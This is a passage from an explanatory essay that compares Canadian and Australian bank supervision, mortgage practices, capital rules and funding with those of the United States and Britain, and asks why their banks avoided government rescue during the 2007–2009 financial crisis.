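# Why Canadian and Australian bank supervision fared better in the 2008 crisis

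## What happened to Canadian and Australian banks between 2007 and 2009

The global financial crisis of 2007–2009 began with losses on American home loans and led governments in the United States and Europe to rescue many of their largest banks. But no large bank failed in Canada or Australia, and neither government had to put public money into a bank to keep it solvent.

*Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (Arjani and Paulin, 2013) puts the losses of the world's banks at more than US$1.5 trillion. Of 78 of the largest banks, two went bankrupt during 2008 and 2009, seven were taken over by another bank or the state, and thirty received capital from a government. None of the six big Canadian banks was among these 39, which made up half the group.

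In 2009 Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank who was then advising President Obama, told an audience in Toronto that he favoured an arrangement more like the Canadian system than the American one, according to The Region (2009), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Economists and officials disagree about why the Canadian and Australian banks held up, and whether other countries could copy anything depends on the reason.

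### How the crisis worked

A bank lends far more money than its owners have put in. The owners' money is its capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Suppose a bank funds $100 of loans with $94 of borrowed money and $6 of capital. If it loses $4 on the loans, it has $2 of capital left and can still repay its creditors. If it loses $7, it cannot repay them all in full.

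Capital rules usually multiply each of a bank's assets by a percentage that reflects its risk. The total is the bank's risk-weighted assets. Under the first Basel accord, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital, an ordinary home mortgage counted at half its value and a business loan at full value. A bank with $100 of each therefore had $150 of risk-weighted assets. If it held $12 of capital, its capital ratio was 8 per cent with risk weights and 6 per cent without them.

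Banks also differ in whom they borrow from. Household depositors mostly leave their money where it is, especially when the state insures it. Wholesale funding comes from other institutions and from markets. For example, a bank might borrow $50 million from a pension fund for three months and count on renewing the loan when it falls due. If lenders become nervous and won't renew, the bank has to quickly find $50 million somewhere else.

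American mortgage lenders also raised money through securitisation. A lender pools, say, a thousand mortgages, sells investors claims on the monthly payments, and uses the cash to lend again. By 2000, more than half of American mortgages had been securitised, according to Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2011) in *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*. They point out that securitisation also let banks reduce the capital they were required to hold.

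Structured credit also divided the losses of a pool into layers. In a $100 million pool, for example, one group of investors might bear the first $5 million of losses, a middle group the next $15 million, and a third group any losses beyond that. The middle group would lose nothing if losses came to 5 per cent of the pool and everything if they came to 20 per cent. Banks combined middle layers from many such pools into a new pool and divided that into layers again, creating one kind of collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. When house prices fell across much of the United States at once, the middle layers tended to fail together, and then even the top layer of a CDO could be worth very little. A fairly small change in the forecast of defaults could reduce such a security from nearly full value to nearly nothing, and its holders had no reliable way to choose between forecasts.

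Much of this business took place outside ordinary banks, in the shadow banking system, which is made up of firms that do some of the work of banks under lighter rules or none. Investment banks financed their securities with very short loans, often from money-market funds, which took in savers' cash and promised to return it at a dollar a share. In January 2008 these funds held about US$3 trillion, nearly six times the amount in private American demand deposits, according to Bordo and his co-authors.

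When American borrowers with weak credit histories began to default in large numbers, lenders could not tell which institutions were holding the losses, so they charged all of them more or stopped lending. This affected even countries with hardly any bad mortgages of their own. Australian banks had paid 5 to 8 hundredths of a percentage point above the expected overnight rate to borrow from each other for three months. That premium rose to between 25 and 50 hundredths in 2007 and stayed there for the rest of the decade, according to Davis in *The Australian Financial System in the 2000s*. Elsewhere, institutions that could not renew their borrowing sold assets, which pushed prices down and forced other institutions to record losses on the same kinds of asset.

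The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. A large money-market fund could then no longer repay investors a full dollar a share, and the US Treasury guaranteed such funds to stop a run on them. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (September 2009) dates the worst of the crisis from September 2008 to March 2009. By then, 21 large American, British and European banks had begun raising about US$430 billion in new capital, at first mostly from governments.

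### The two banking systems before the crisis

Canada's "Big Six" banks (Royal Bank of Canada, Toronto-Dominion, Bank of Nova Scotia, Bank of Montreal, CIBC and National Bank) held 96 per cent of the country's deposits and over 90 per cent of its bank assets, according to The Region. They had also bought the large investment dealers, so Canada had no large independent investment banks.

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), created in 1987, supervised Canada's banks. A supervisor is the public body that examines individual banks and can order them to change, while a regulator writes the rules. One body may do both jobs. For example, a regulator might require banks to hold $8 of capital for every $100 of risk-weighted assets. A supervisor might send people to read a bank's loan files, conclude that the bank has overvalued its property loans, and tell it to raise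 more capital or lend less.

Australia had 54 licensed banks in March 2007, but four of them (Commonwealth Bank, Westpac, National Australia Bank and ANZ) held 65 per cent of the assets. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which dates from 1998, supervised banks, insurers and most pension funds. Davis puts the banks' assets at 1.14 times annual national output in 2007, below the average of 1.31 in other high-income countries.

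Residential property made up 59 per cent of Australian banks' loans in 2009, compared with 32.5 per cent in Canada, 38 per cent in the United States and 14.5 per cent in the United Kingdom. Davis warns that countries report these figures differently, particularly for securitised loans, so the gaps may partly reflect reporting methods. Still, the figures alone would suggest that a housing bust would do the most harm in Australia. Davis takes the absence of such harm as a sign that Australian banks were less exposed to property prices than the size of their mortgage books suggests, perhaps because they lent more carefully.

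Australian banks had a more obvious weakness in their funding. Tumbarello estimates in *Australian, New Zealand Banks Remain Sound During Global Crisis* that wholesale lenders supplied about half of it. Many of those lenders were abroad. But the banks did little trading. In the years just before the crisis, the five largest drew about 5 per cent of their income from trading and holding securities, while large global banks earned as much as a third of theirs from market activities.

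### What "fared better" means

The claim rests on several outcomes that outsiders can check. The Canadian entries in the table come from Arjani and Paulin. The Australian profits and all the share-price falls come from the March 2009 issue of the Reserve Bank of Australia's review, and the American and British profits come from the September issue.

| Outcome | Canada | Australia | United States | United Kingdom |
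|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government capital for large banks | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Bank profits | Return on equity fell but stayed well above zero | Return on equity of 15% a year in the half-year to late 2008 (five largest banks) | Insured banks lost US$12 billion in 2008 | Five largest banks lost £20 billion in the second half of 2008 |
| Bank share prices | Fell, then recovered strongly | Down 46% from their peak by March 2009 | Down about 75% | Down about 75% |

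Banks in both countries lost money on some loans and securities. The six Canadian banks wrote down more than US$47 billion between 2007 and 2009, roughly 3 per cent of the world total, and their loan losses came mainly from businesses rather than households. In Australia, the five largest banks set aside A$5.3 billion for bad debts in half a year, up from A$1.4 billion in the same period a year earlier, and their profits fell by about 13 per cent. Troubled loans reached about 1 per cent of Australian bank assets, compared with more than 6 per cent during the country's banking crisis in the early 1990s.

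Investors and rating agencies took a favourable view of the major Australian banks. Standard & Poor's kept all four at AA, and only seven others among the world's hundred largest banking groups had a rating as good or better. In the second half of 2008, when many foreign banks could get capital only from their governments, the four raised A$18 billion from private shareholders at a modest discount to the market price. Bank shares fell 46 per cent, in line with the Australian market as a whole, so shareholders do not seem to have singled out the banks.

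The Canadian and Australian economies also fared better than the American one. The American recession was the worst since the 1930s, while Canada's was milder than its recessions of the early 1980s and early 1990s, as Bordo and colleagues note. Australia avoided a recession, according to Davis. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because sound banks soften a downturn by continuing to lend, but a mild downturn also makes banks look sounder because fewer borrowers default. The Reserve Bank of Australia cited the mildness of the slowdown as one reason for the banks' resilience.

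The international rankings that many articles cited at the time deserve less weight. In 2008 the World Economic Forum ranked Canada's banks first in the world for soundness and America's fortieth. *Our so-called genius banks*, in Maclean's, pointed out that the Forum had asked 75 Canadian executives what they thought of Canadian banks, and executives elsewhere what they thought of theirs, rather than comparing balance sheets.

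Canadian and Australian banks fared better, but some other parts of the two countries' financial systems did not. A Canadian market for asset-backed commercial paper, a type of short-term debt, froze in 2007. In Australia, several heavily indebted investment companies collapsed, and at the end of the decade savers still had about A$20 billion stuck in property and mortgage funds that had suspended withdrawals.

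### Survival, cause and understanding

The survival of Canadian and Australian banks does not prove that their supervisors were the reason. Even if they were, it would not follow that the supervisors understood what they were overseeing. People who praise the two countries often make all three claims without separating them.

The best-supported claim is that the banks survived, but they had public support. Arjani and Paulin do not count emergency central bank loans or state guarantees of a bank's debts as bailouts, though they accept that such help could have kept a bank out of distress. Both countries gave this help on a large scale. However, Canadian and Australian banks received no public capital, unlike banks in the United States and Britain.

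It is much harder to show that the supervisors were the cause. Arjani, who worked at OSFI, and Paulin, who worked at the Bank of Canada, argue that Canadian banks managed their risks well and that the authorities actively encouraged them to, but they leave other possible causes aside. Much of the favourable testimony on both countries also comes from officials. Their opinions are useful because they saw figures that outsiders did not, but they were in part judging their own work. Davis, a professor of finance in Melbourne, reviewed the possible causes for Australia and judged it difficult, if not impossible, to say how much each had contributed. It would help to compare the two countries with others that had similar supervisors and worse results, or weaker supervisors and equally good results.

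A bank can survive a crisis because its supervisors saw the danger coming, or because the danger happened to be one it could bear. Laker (2010), who chaired APRA throughout the crisis, acknowledged in *The Australian banking system under stress?* that it would have taken a brave person in October 2008 to forecast how well things would turn out.

In 2005–06, Australia's five largest banks ran a stress test, which estimates how a bank would fare under specified adverse conditions. The International Monetary Fund designed it with APRA, the Reserve Bank and the Treasury. The scenario combined a 30 per cent fall in house prices, a short recession, and trouble for the banks in renewing their foreign borrowing. The banks' projected profits fell by 40 per cent at the lowest point, but none of them made a loss. The trouble with foreign borrowing closely resembled what happened in 2008. But the scenario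 also assumed that the world economy would keep growing, although every earlier Australian recession had come with a global downturn, and the banks faced one in October 2008. APRA and its partners had recognised that the banks were vulnerable through their foreign borrowing, but had not tested them in a global downturn, when that weakness would be most dangerous.

Six explanations for the banks' survival have serious support. Canadian and Australian lenders may have made safer mortgages and kept most of them on their own books, so that they would bear the losses from any defaults. Stricter capital rules, and in Canada a steadier base of deposits, may have left the banks better able to absorb losses and less dependent on lenders who might withdraw their money. The few large banks that faced little competition may have had too much future profit to risk losing. OSFI and APRA may have used stronger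 powers and closer contact with the banks to stop bad practices early. Governments may have supported the banks while markets were shut, with guarantees in Australia and purchases of mortgages in Canada. The two countries may also have been lucky, since at least one Australian bank had already bought a moderate amount of CDOs when the crisis came, and Davis thinks the banks might have held more if it had started later.

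## Simpler mortgages kept on the banks' own books

The most direct explanation for why Canada and Australia fared better is that their home loans were better than those in the United States. Canadian and Australian banks mostly offered a few plain kinds of mortgage and kept the loans they made. By this explanation, few borrowers defaulted, each default cost the bank little, and banks and supervisors could tell what the loans were worth.

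### How the mortgages worked

A Canadian lender typically set the monthly payments to clear the debt in 25 years (the amortisation period), but the contract and its interest rate lasted only five years (the term). The borrower then renewed at the market rate or moved to a different bank. On a $300,000 loan at 6 per cent, the payment is about $1,930 a month, and the borrower still owes about $270,000 after five years. If rates have risen to 8 per cent by then, the payment goes up to about $2,260.

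*Canadian Mortgage Market Primer* (Lascelles, 2010) traces Canada's five-year mortgage term to two laws, and nobody seems to have chosen the term to make banks safer. Under the first law, Canada's public deposit insurer covered term deposits of up to five years, so banks could raise five-year money cheaply. The second let anyone with a longer mortgage repay it after five years for a penalty of no more than three months' interest, which made longer loans costly to offer.

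The standard American mortgage had a fixed rate for 30 years, and the borrower could repay it early if rates fell. A bank that funds such a loan with deposits can lose money if rates rise, because it may have to pay depositors 8 per cent while collecting 5 per cent on the loan. Bordo and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason American banks sold their mortgages. Canadian banks had less need to sell, because the borrower had to refinance every five years.

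A federally regulated Canadian lender had to insure any mortgage for more than 80 per cent of the home's value, either with Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation (CMHC), a government agency, or with a private insurer. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the government backed all of CMHC's obligations and 90 per cent of the private insurers'. Insurers examined the borrower and the property themselves. Usually, housing costs could not exceed 32 per cent of a household's pre-tax income, and payments on all debts could not exceed 40 per cent.

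American lenders had similar formal limits, but differed partly in the interest rate they used for the calculation. Estevão, Duttagupta and colleagues (2009) report in *Canada*, a set of International Monetary Fund staff studies, that Canadian lenders usually tested adjustable-rate borrowers against the higher three-year fixed rate. Until shortly before the study, American lenders had commonly used the low introductory rate, so a borrower could qualify for a loan that would become unaffordable two or three years later.

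Most Canadian lenders had recourse, which is the right to pursue a borrower's other assets and income if selling the home does not cover the debt. If a borrower owes $320,000 on a home that sells for $280,000, a lender with recourse can pursue the borrower for the remaining $40,000, while a lender without it takes the loss. Alberta did not always allow recourse, and Saskatchewan allowed it only on refinanced mortgages. Many American states did not allow recourse on home loans or made it very difficult to use.

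Australian lenders had recourse too, but most of their mortgages carried variable rates, so banks could pass increases in their own borrowing costs on to existing customers. According to Davis, the gap between the standard mortgage rate and the central bank's overnight rate widened from 1.8 percentage points at the start of 2008 to 2.9 points by the end of 2009.

### Why it matters who keeps the loan

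Suppose a careful check of a borrower's income costs $500 and reduces the chance of default from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. If a default would cost $40,000, the check saves the owner of the loan $800 on average. A bank that intends to keep the loan, a practice called originate-to-hold, therefore has good reason to pay for the check. Under originate-to-distribute, the lender sells the loan soon after making it. Unless buyers can tell checked loans from unchecked ones, the lender earns the same fee with or without the check and saves $500 by skipping it.

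Canadian lenders had securitised only about 10 per cent of mortgages in 2000, when the American share was above half, according to Bordo and his co-authors. James MacGee, in the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Why Didn't Canada's Housing Market Go Bust?* (2009), puts the 2007 shares at roughly 25 per cent in Canada and nearly 60 per cent in the United States. Canada's share was therefore rising but still far below the American one. Most of the securitised Canadian loans also carried a government guarantee, which came with limits on borrowers' debt payments and repayment periods.

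In Australia, securitisation's share of housing credit rose from about 12.5 per cent at the start of the decade to 22.5 per cent just before the crisis. Smaller lenders relied on it far more than large ones. At the end of 2009, securitised loans equalled less than 1 per cent of the four major banks' domestic assets, compared with about 21 per cent at other Australian-owned banks. One large securitiser, RAMS Home Loans, had trouble financing itself in August 2007, soon after listing on the stock exchange. David Lewis, a general manager at APRA, argued in *APRA's recipe for avoiding disaster* that most lenders had less reason to chase volume without regard to risk because they kept their loans.

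Keeping a mortgage on its books gave a Canadian bank less reason to check the borrower if the loan was insured. Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation (2008) told lenders that its insurance eliminated their loan losses, so a bank that kept a fully insured loan had little more to lose from a default than an American lender that had sold the loan. Estevão and colleagues report that 55 per cent of Canadian bank mortgages were uninsured and below 80 per cent of the home's value. For the other 45 per cent, the insurer had more reason than the bank to check the borrower, and its rules probably did more to maintain standards than the bank's fear of loss.

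Insurance may also have helped by giving Canadian lenders a reason to stay in the regulated system. The Center for American Progress points out that only regulated lenders could get the state-backed insurance. American lenders, by contrast, could often raise their returns by selling loans to lightly regulated vehicles.

### A 30 per cent fall in house prices

A buyer who puts down $80,000 on a $400,000 house borrows the other $320,000, or 80 per cent of the price. If the house's value then falls to $280,000 but the buyer keeps paying, the bank loses nothing. If the buyer defaults, the bank sells the house and is $40,000 short, or 12.5 per cent of the loan, ignoring selling costs and any earlier repayments. The bank might recover some of that through recourse to the borrower. If one borrower in twenty defaults, a bank with a large book of such loans loses about 0.6 per cent of what it lent.

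Suppose instead that the buyer put down $20,000 and took an insured loan of $380,000, or 95 per cent of the price. A default would leave a shortfall of $100,000, more than a quarter of the loan. The insurer would pay the shortfall, so the bank would lose nothing. If a private insurer had failed and the government covered 90 per cent of the claim, the bank would lose the remaining $10,000.

A middle layer of structured credit might absorb the losses between 3 per cent and 7 per cent on a $100 million pool of mortgages, so its holders have $4 million at stake. They have lost nothing when the pool has lost 3 per cent, but by 5 per cent they have lost $2 million, or half their money. The same rise in losses would leave someone who owned the whole pool only 2 per cent worse off.

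| Asset | Loss to the holder after the fall | What a supervisor must know to value it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% loan, uninsured | $40,000 if the borrower defaults | The debt, the value of the house, the chance of default and what recourse would recover |
| 95% loan, insured | Nothing while the insurer pays | Whether the policy is valid, and whether the insurer or the state can pay |
| Security absorbing pool losses of 3% to 7% | Nothing if the pool loses 3%, half if it loses 5% | The quality of every loan in the pool, how far borrowers will default together, and the order in which investors take losses |

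Errors in estimating defaults also do more damage in the third case. Suppose the pool contains uninsured 95 per cent loans, each of which loses about 26 per cent of its value if the borrower defaults. The pool loses 3 per cent when about 11 per cent of borrowers default, and 5 per cent when 19 per cent do. Within that range, underestimating the default rate by five percentage points overstates the security's value by about a third of its original amount. The same error on a book of 80 per cent loans changes the bank's loss by about 0.6 per cent of the loans.

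Errors of that size were easy to make. MacGee cites research on American subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with poor credit histories or incomes that were hard to document. After twelve months, 1.5 per cent of the loans made between 2000 and 2004 had defaulted, compared with 8 per cent of those made in 2007. Anyone who relied on the earlier loans would have underestimated the default rate of the later ones by a factor of about five.

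A supervisor can look up the first loan in the bank's own files and compare the house with recent local sales. To value the security, the supervisor may need records of thousands of loans made by other firms in another country. But a loan that is easy to value can still be a bad one. If 30 per cent of borrowers with uninsured 95 per cent loans defaulted after this fall in prices, their bank would lose about 8 per cent of what it had lent them, enough to use up the capital of many banks. Irish banks failed largely because of ordinary property loans they had kept.

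### Evidence from the housing booms

MacGee compared Canada and the United States partly to find out whether low interest rates had caused the American housing bust. Both central banks cut rates sharply early in the decade, and mortgage rates in the two countries moved closely together. Yet American house prices rose nearly twice as much as Canadian ones between 2000 and 2006. Interest rates therefore could not explain the difference, and MacGee thinks lending standards did. In the most cited estimate, subprime lenders had 22 per cent of the American market in 2006 and about 5 per cent of the Canadian one. Lascelles estimates that the subprime share peaked almost three times as high in the United States as in Canada. Canadian subprime lenders also mostly avoided interest-only loans and loans on which the debt grew over time.

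The timing of the defaults is stronger evidence. Unemployment was steady through 2007 and early 2008, at roughly 5 per cent in the United States and 6 per cent in Canada, yet American borrowers were already falling behind on their mortgages. This suggests that many had loans they could not afford even in a reasonable job market. Canadian arrears began to rise only after unemployment did. In March 2010, 0.44 per cent of Canadian mortgages were at least three months behind, compared with 7.01 per cent of American prime mortgages at the end of 2009.

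Lascelles, who worked for Toronto-Dominion's securities arm, assumed that Canadian lenders would recover 80 per cent of an uninsured loan in default, and estimated their expected losses at less than 0.1 per cent a year. Even if Canadian arrears had reached the American level for prime loans and every borrower in arrears had defaulted, lenders would have lost only 1.4 per cent under the same assumption.

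Down payments seem to explain less than one might expect. Shortly before the bust, about 21 per cent of American mortgages exceeded 80 per cent of the home's value, compared with 15 per cent of Canadian ones. But the share that exceeded the home's full value was nearly the same, at 5.3 per cent in the United States in 2007 and 4.9 per cent in Canada in 2006. The American figures had hardly changed since 1999, although the loans had become much riskier in other ways.

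The best comparison for Australia uses an indicator that economists at the Bank for International Settlements developed to warn of banking crises. It measures how far total credit, as a share of national output, has risen above its trend. For example, if the trend is 120 per cent of output and actual credit is 128 per cent, the gap is 8 points. A similar gap is calculated for property prices. When the gaps pass certain thresholds, a banking crisis becomes more likely.

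Remolona (2011) applied both measures to the United States and Australia in *Discussion*, a comment on Davis's paper. The American credit gap exceeded 6 per cent, the top of the danger range, between 2001 and 2008, and the property gap was in or above its own danger range from 2002 to 2007. Australia's credit gap also exceeded the danger range for a time before the crisis, and its property gap was in the range for several years. Of the two countries, only the United States had a banking crisis, and Remolona concluded that the quality of the credit mattered more than the quantity.

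This is reasonable, but the indicators do not measure lending quality, which Remolona inferred from accounts of deteriorating American lending standards. A warning that indicates only a higher chance of a crisis will sometimes be a false alarm, and the warning for Australia may have been one. Still, it counts against the idea that Australian banks survived because Australians had borrowed cautiously. According to Davis, new borrowers' housing debts rose from about 225 per cent of their income to more than 300 per cent over the decade, and loans to landlords and other property investors made up around a third of approvals.

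### What the mortgages cannot explain

Canadian house prices dropped by about 10 per cent in late 2008 and then recovered, while Australian prices kept rising. Lascelles names the absence of a housing crash, along with the small subprime market, as by far the main reason so few Canadians fell behind on their mortgages. The loans may therefore look good partly because nothing tested them severely. MacGee would reply that bad loans help cause crashes, since defaults lead to forced sales, which push prices down and cause more defaults. If so, sound lending partly explains why neither country had a crash. Even so, the events of 2008 do not show how Canadian or Australian mortgages would have performed in one.

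Careful lending at home also could not protect a bank from losses on structured credit bought from abroad. Davis suggests that mortgage lending indirectly limited such purchases in Australia. The major banks could profitably lend everything they borrowed overseas to Australian home buyers, so they had little reason to borrow more to buy CDOs.

Canadian standards were also slipping. By the middle of 2008, a borrower could get an insured mortgage with no down payment and take 40 years to repay it. On a $300,000 loan at 6 per cent, repaying over 40 years instead of 25 reduces the monthly payment from about $1,930 to $1,650. But after five years the borrower has repaid only about $10,500 of the loan instead of $30,000, and so has much less protection against a fall in house prices.

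In July 2008 the federal government tightened the rules for insured loans, requiring a down payment of at least 5 per cent and cutting the maximum repayment period to 35 years. Every federally regulated lender had to insure its riskier mortgages, so one change in the insurance rules applied to all of them at once, which is an advantage of the Canadian design. However, the government acted about a year after the American mortgage market had begun to fail, and some subprime lenders had already left Canada because they could no longer raise money. MacGee accepts that Canada may simply have been lucky to adopt American innovations late. With two or three more years of growth, the Canadian subprime market might have looked considerably worse.

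Australian lenders made low-documentation loans, mainly to self-employed people who could not easily prove their income, and relied largely on the borrower's own statement of it. These loans had simple terms, but a supervisor could not tell from the file whether the borrower could afford the repayments. They are a reason to doubt that Australian lending was uniformly careful, though Davis found no significant decline in standards like the one that followed deregulation in the 1980s.

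Another objection is that some of these features moved risk away from the banks without reducing it. Recourse lets lenders claim a household's savings and wages to recover mortgage debt. Compulsory insurance with a government guarantee makes taxpayers responsible for the riskiest loans, and it may encourage more of them. The C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian research body, argues that governments have stimulated more mortgage lending than markets would have supported. But it also sees a case for a public backstop, because a nationwide housing shock can be too large for a country's own financial institutions to absorb. Moving risk elsewhere is a good explanation for why the banks survived, but it doesn't show that the whole system was safer. Supervisors also can't tell from banks' accounts alone how much risk households and the state have taken on.

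Variable rates helped Australian households in 2008 because the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its rate quickly. Households' interest payments fell as a share of their income, even though the banks were charging a wider margin. If inflation had forced the Reserve Bank to raise rates instead, borrowers' payments would have risen while some of them were losing their jobs.

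## Stricter capital rules and steadier funding

Canada required its banks to hold more capital against loan losses than the international minimum, while Australia was stricter about what counted as capital. Canadian banks also relied more on ordinary deposits than most large banks did. By this explanation, the banks survived because they could absorb larger losses and had less borrowing to renew during the crisis.

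### The capital rules

The Basel accord distinguished two grades of capital. Tier 1 capital is mainly common shares and the profits a bank has kept. Total capital adds weaker forms, such as long-term debt that the bank repays only after its depositors and most other creditors. The accord set a minimum for each as a share of risk-weighted assets. Canada set higher targets, and it also capped the assets-to-capital multiple, which ignores risk weights. Jackson (2009), in *Financial Market Supervision*, a report for the US Congress, gives the Canadian and Basel figures:

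| Measure | Formula | Basel accord | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 ratio | Tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | At least 4% | At least 7% |
| Total capital ratio | Total capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | At least 8% | At least 10% |
| Assets-to-capital multiple | Total assets ÷ total capital | No limit | At most 20 |

Canada also controlled the quality of Tier 1 capital. At least 75 per cent had to be common equity, and no more than 15 per cent could be "innovative instruments", securities that count as capital but resemble debt. A Canadian bank with $100 of risk-weighted assets therefore needed at least $5.25 of common equity, more than the $4 of total Tier 1 capital that the accord required.

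Suppose a bank holds $100 of home mortgages, which count at half their value. Its risk-weighted assets are $50, so the Basel minimum of 8 per cent requires $4 of capital. But the bank's assets would then be 25 times its capital, above the Canadian cap of 20. To meet the cap, it needs $5 of capital.

Canada's 10 per cent target also required $5 for these mortgages. The cap made a difference when the bank added safer assets. Government bonds carried a risk weight of zero, so a bank could buy another $100 of them with no extra capital under the risk-weighted rules, but the cap required another $5. The cap was stricter than the 10 per cent target whenever a bank's assets had an average risk weight below 50 per cent.

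The cap would be a poor rule on its own because it gives banks a reason to prefer riskier assets. A bank needs the same $5 of capital for $100 of government bonds as for $100 of loans to property developers, and the loans pay more interest. The risk-weighted target corrects this by requiring $10 for the loans. But if the risk weights are too low, the bank looks stronger than it is, and the cap then limits the assets it can hold for each dollar of capital.

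Canadian banks had not always kept their leverage this low. *Regulatory Constraints on Leverage*, a Bank of Canada article, traces the major banks' average multiple from the early 1960s to a peak of about 40 in 1980. A law that year let the authorities limit the multiple, and they set the limit at 30 from 1982 to 1991. The earlier peak suggests that the conservative financial culture Estevão and colleagues count among Canada's advantages had not been enough to restrain the banks before there was a rule.

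A cap on leverage cannot explain what happened in Australia. *Regulatory Constraints on Leverage* (2012) lists only Canada, the United States (for its commercial banks) and Switzerland (which had introduced its limit recently) as having one. Australia was strict instead in the definitions used in its capital rules. According to Davis, ANZ calculated in September 2008 that its Tier 1 ratio would have been about 2 percentage points higher under British or Canadian rules.

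Suppose a bank has $8 of recognised capital and $100 of risk-weighted assets under Australian rules, for a ratio of 8 per cent. If another country's rules recognise $9 of capital in the same bank and put its risk-weighted assets at $90, the ratio becomes 10 per cent, although nothing about the bank has changed. A Canadian bank at 10 per cent and an Australian bank at 8 per cent might therefore be equally strong. ANZ's figure covers only one bank, which had an interest in looking strong to investors. Such comparisons are still not straightforward. OSFI's *Benchmarking Canadian Bank Capital Ratios to International Peers* (2026) compares risk weights as well as capital ratios.

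Australia adopted Basel II, a new version of the accord, in January 2008. The new rules let large banks with approved systems use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has $4 of capital and $100 of mortgages, and its model lowers the weight on them from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. Its capital ratio rises from 8 per cent to 20 per cent, but it can absorb no more losses than before, and its assets are still 25 times its capital. Davis reports that Australian banks' calculated risk-weighted assets fell when the new rules began. A supervisor can work out the multiple from a balance sheet, but has to understand the bank's model to judge the risk-weighted ratio.

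### How much a bank can lose

A bank at the Canadian cap has $5 of capital for every $100 of assets, so a 5 per cent fall in the value of its assets wipes out that capital. With assets at 30 times capital, a fall of 3.3 per cent is enough, and at the Canadian peak of 40 times, a fall of 2.5 per cent is enough.

High leverage also causes trouble well before a bank fails. If the bank at 20 times capital loses $1, it has $4 of capital and $99 of assets, a multiple of almost 25. To get back to 20, it can raise about $1 from shareholders, or sell $19 of assets and use the money to repay debt. After the same loss, the bank at 30 times capital has $2.33 of capital and a multiple of 42. To get back to 30 through asset sales, it would have to sell $29 worth. In a crisis, when buyers are few, the second bank is much more likely to have to sell at a bad price and lose more.

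### A test on 72 banks

Huang and Ratnovski (2009), in *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?*, tested whether capital and funding could explain which banks got into trouble. They studied the 72 largest commercial banks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An earlier version of their analysis, a chapter in the paper by Estevão and colleagues, describes the method and gives the estimates.

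The sample included every commercial bank in these countries with more than €100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. The study calculated three ratios from each bank's accounts at that date: equity to total assets, deposits to total assets, and liquid assets (those a bank can quickly turn into cash) to debts. It measured how far each bank's share price fell between January 2007 and January 2009, and recorded whether the fall exceeded 70 or 85 per cent and whether a government intervened to relieve serious distress. It used regression to estimate how well each ratio predicted these outcomes with the other ratios and the bank's size held constant.

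Deposit funding was the most reliable predictor. In the simplest version of the regression, a bank's share price fell about 5 percentage points less if deposits made up 10 percentage points more of its funding. The capital ratio barely predicted the size of the fall. Liquid assets helped to predict outright failures and the very largest share-price falls, but not ordinary falls.

Very low capital did matter, however. In the study, banks with equity below 4 per cent of assets had share-price falls about 22 points larger than otherwise similar banks. Deposits below half of assets added about 13 points to the fall. Above 4 per cent, more capital did not help, and the estimate suggests it went with slightly larger falls. This is probably because a number of American banks had plenty of capital before the crisis and then lost it on bad assets.

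Capital and deposits could also partly substitute for each other. The estimates imply that, for a bank with equity equal to 4 per cent of its assets, 10 extra percentage points of deposit funding reduced the share-price fall by about 7 percentage points. For a bank with 6 per cent, the same increase reduced it by less than 2 points. This makes sense because wholesale lenders have the most reason to withdraw from a bank that a small loss could ruin.

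Jackson reproduces figures for many of the banks in the study. These eight show how much they varied:

| Bank | Equity as % of assets | Deposits as % of assets | Liquid assets as % of liabilities | Fall in share price | Rescue or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock (UK) | 3.2 | 28.7 | 6.7 | 100% | Nationalised |
| UBS (Switzerland) | 2.3 | 64.1 | 65.2 | 79% | Government capital |
| Citigroup (US) | 6.4 | 37.8 | 39.5 | 94% | Government capital and guarantees |
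| Washington Mutual (US) | 8.5 | 74.6 | 4.8 | 100% | Failed |
| CIBC (Canada) | 4.1 | 68.2 | 26.0 | 54% | None |
| Royal Bank (Canada) | 4.3 | 65.1 | 32.1 | 44% | None |
| National Australia Bank | 5.7 | 51.7 | 11.2 | 53% | None |
| Westpac (Australia) | 5.3 | 74.1 | 10.4 | 38% | None |

Canadian banks stood out more for their deposits than for their capital. When the 72 banks are ranked from least equity to most, CIBC is 20th, Royal Bank 21st, Bank of Montreal 28th and Bank of Nova Scotia 29th. Only Toronto-Dominion, at 42nd, is in the stronger half. In a similar ranking by deposits, the five banks are between 51st and 64th. CIBC's assets were about 24 times its equity, which the cap of 20 allowed because it also counted weaker forms of capital.

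The chapter in the International Monetary Fund's country paper nevertheless describes Canadian banks' capital as ample, and calls capital a key determinant of how banks performed. In a column about their later paper, Ratnovski and Huang describe Canadian balance sheets as broadly similar to those of other large banks, except in their funding. They wrote both studies using the same sample, and the difference is mostly one of emphasis. All the Canadian banks had enough capital by the 4 per cent standard, but CIBC exceeded it by only a tenth of a percentage point. If the danger had begun at 4.5 per cent, both CIBC and Royal Bank would have fallen short. Investors do not seem to have considered the capital ample. Jackson notes that Canadian banks came under market pressure to raise their capital ratios during the crisis, and that they apparently did so with private money.

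The Canadian rules may have kept every large bank out of the most dangerous range of leverage. At the end of 2006, equity was 2.1 per cent of assets at Deutsche Bank and 2.3 per cent at UBS, so their assets were about 48 and 43 times their equity. Banks could reach such levels under the Basel accord by holding assets with low risk weights, but the Canadian cap would have made that very difficult.

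The regression does not show how much capital and deposits each contributed. It included only five Canadian and four Australian banks, and banks in the same country shared an economy, a housing market and a government, so its 72 banks provide much less than 72 independent tests. None of the three ratios measures the quality of a bank's assets. Washington Mutual failed despite having twice the equity ratio of CIBC and the highest share of deposits in Jackson's tables. Neither capital nor deposits can save a bank whose loans are bad enough, which is a reason to think that the better mortgages in Canada and Australia mattered too.

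### Why Canadian banks had more deposits

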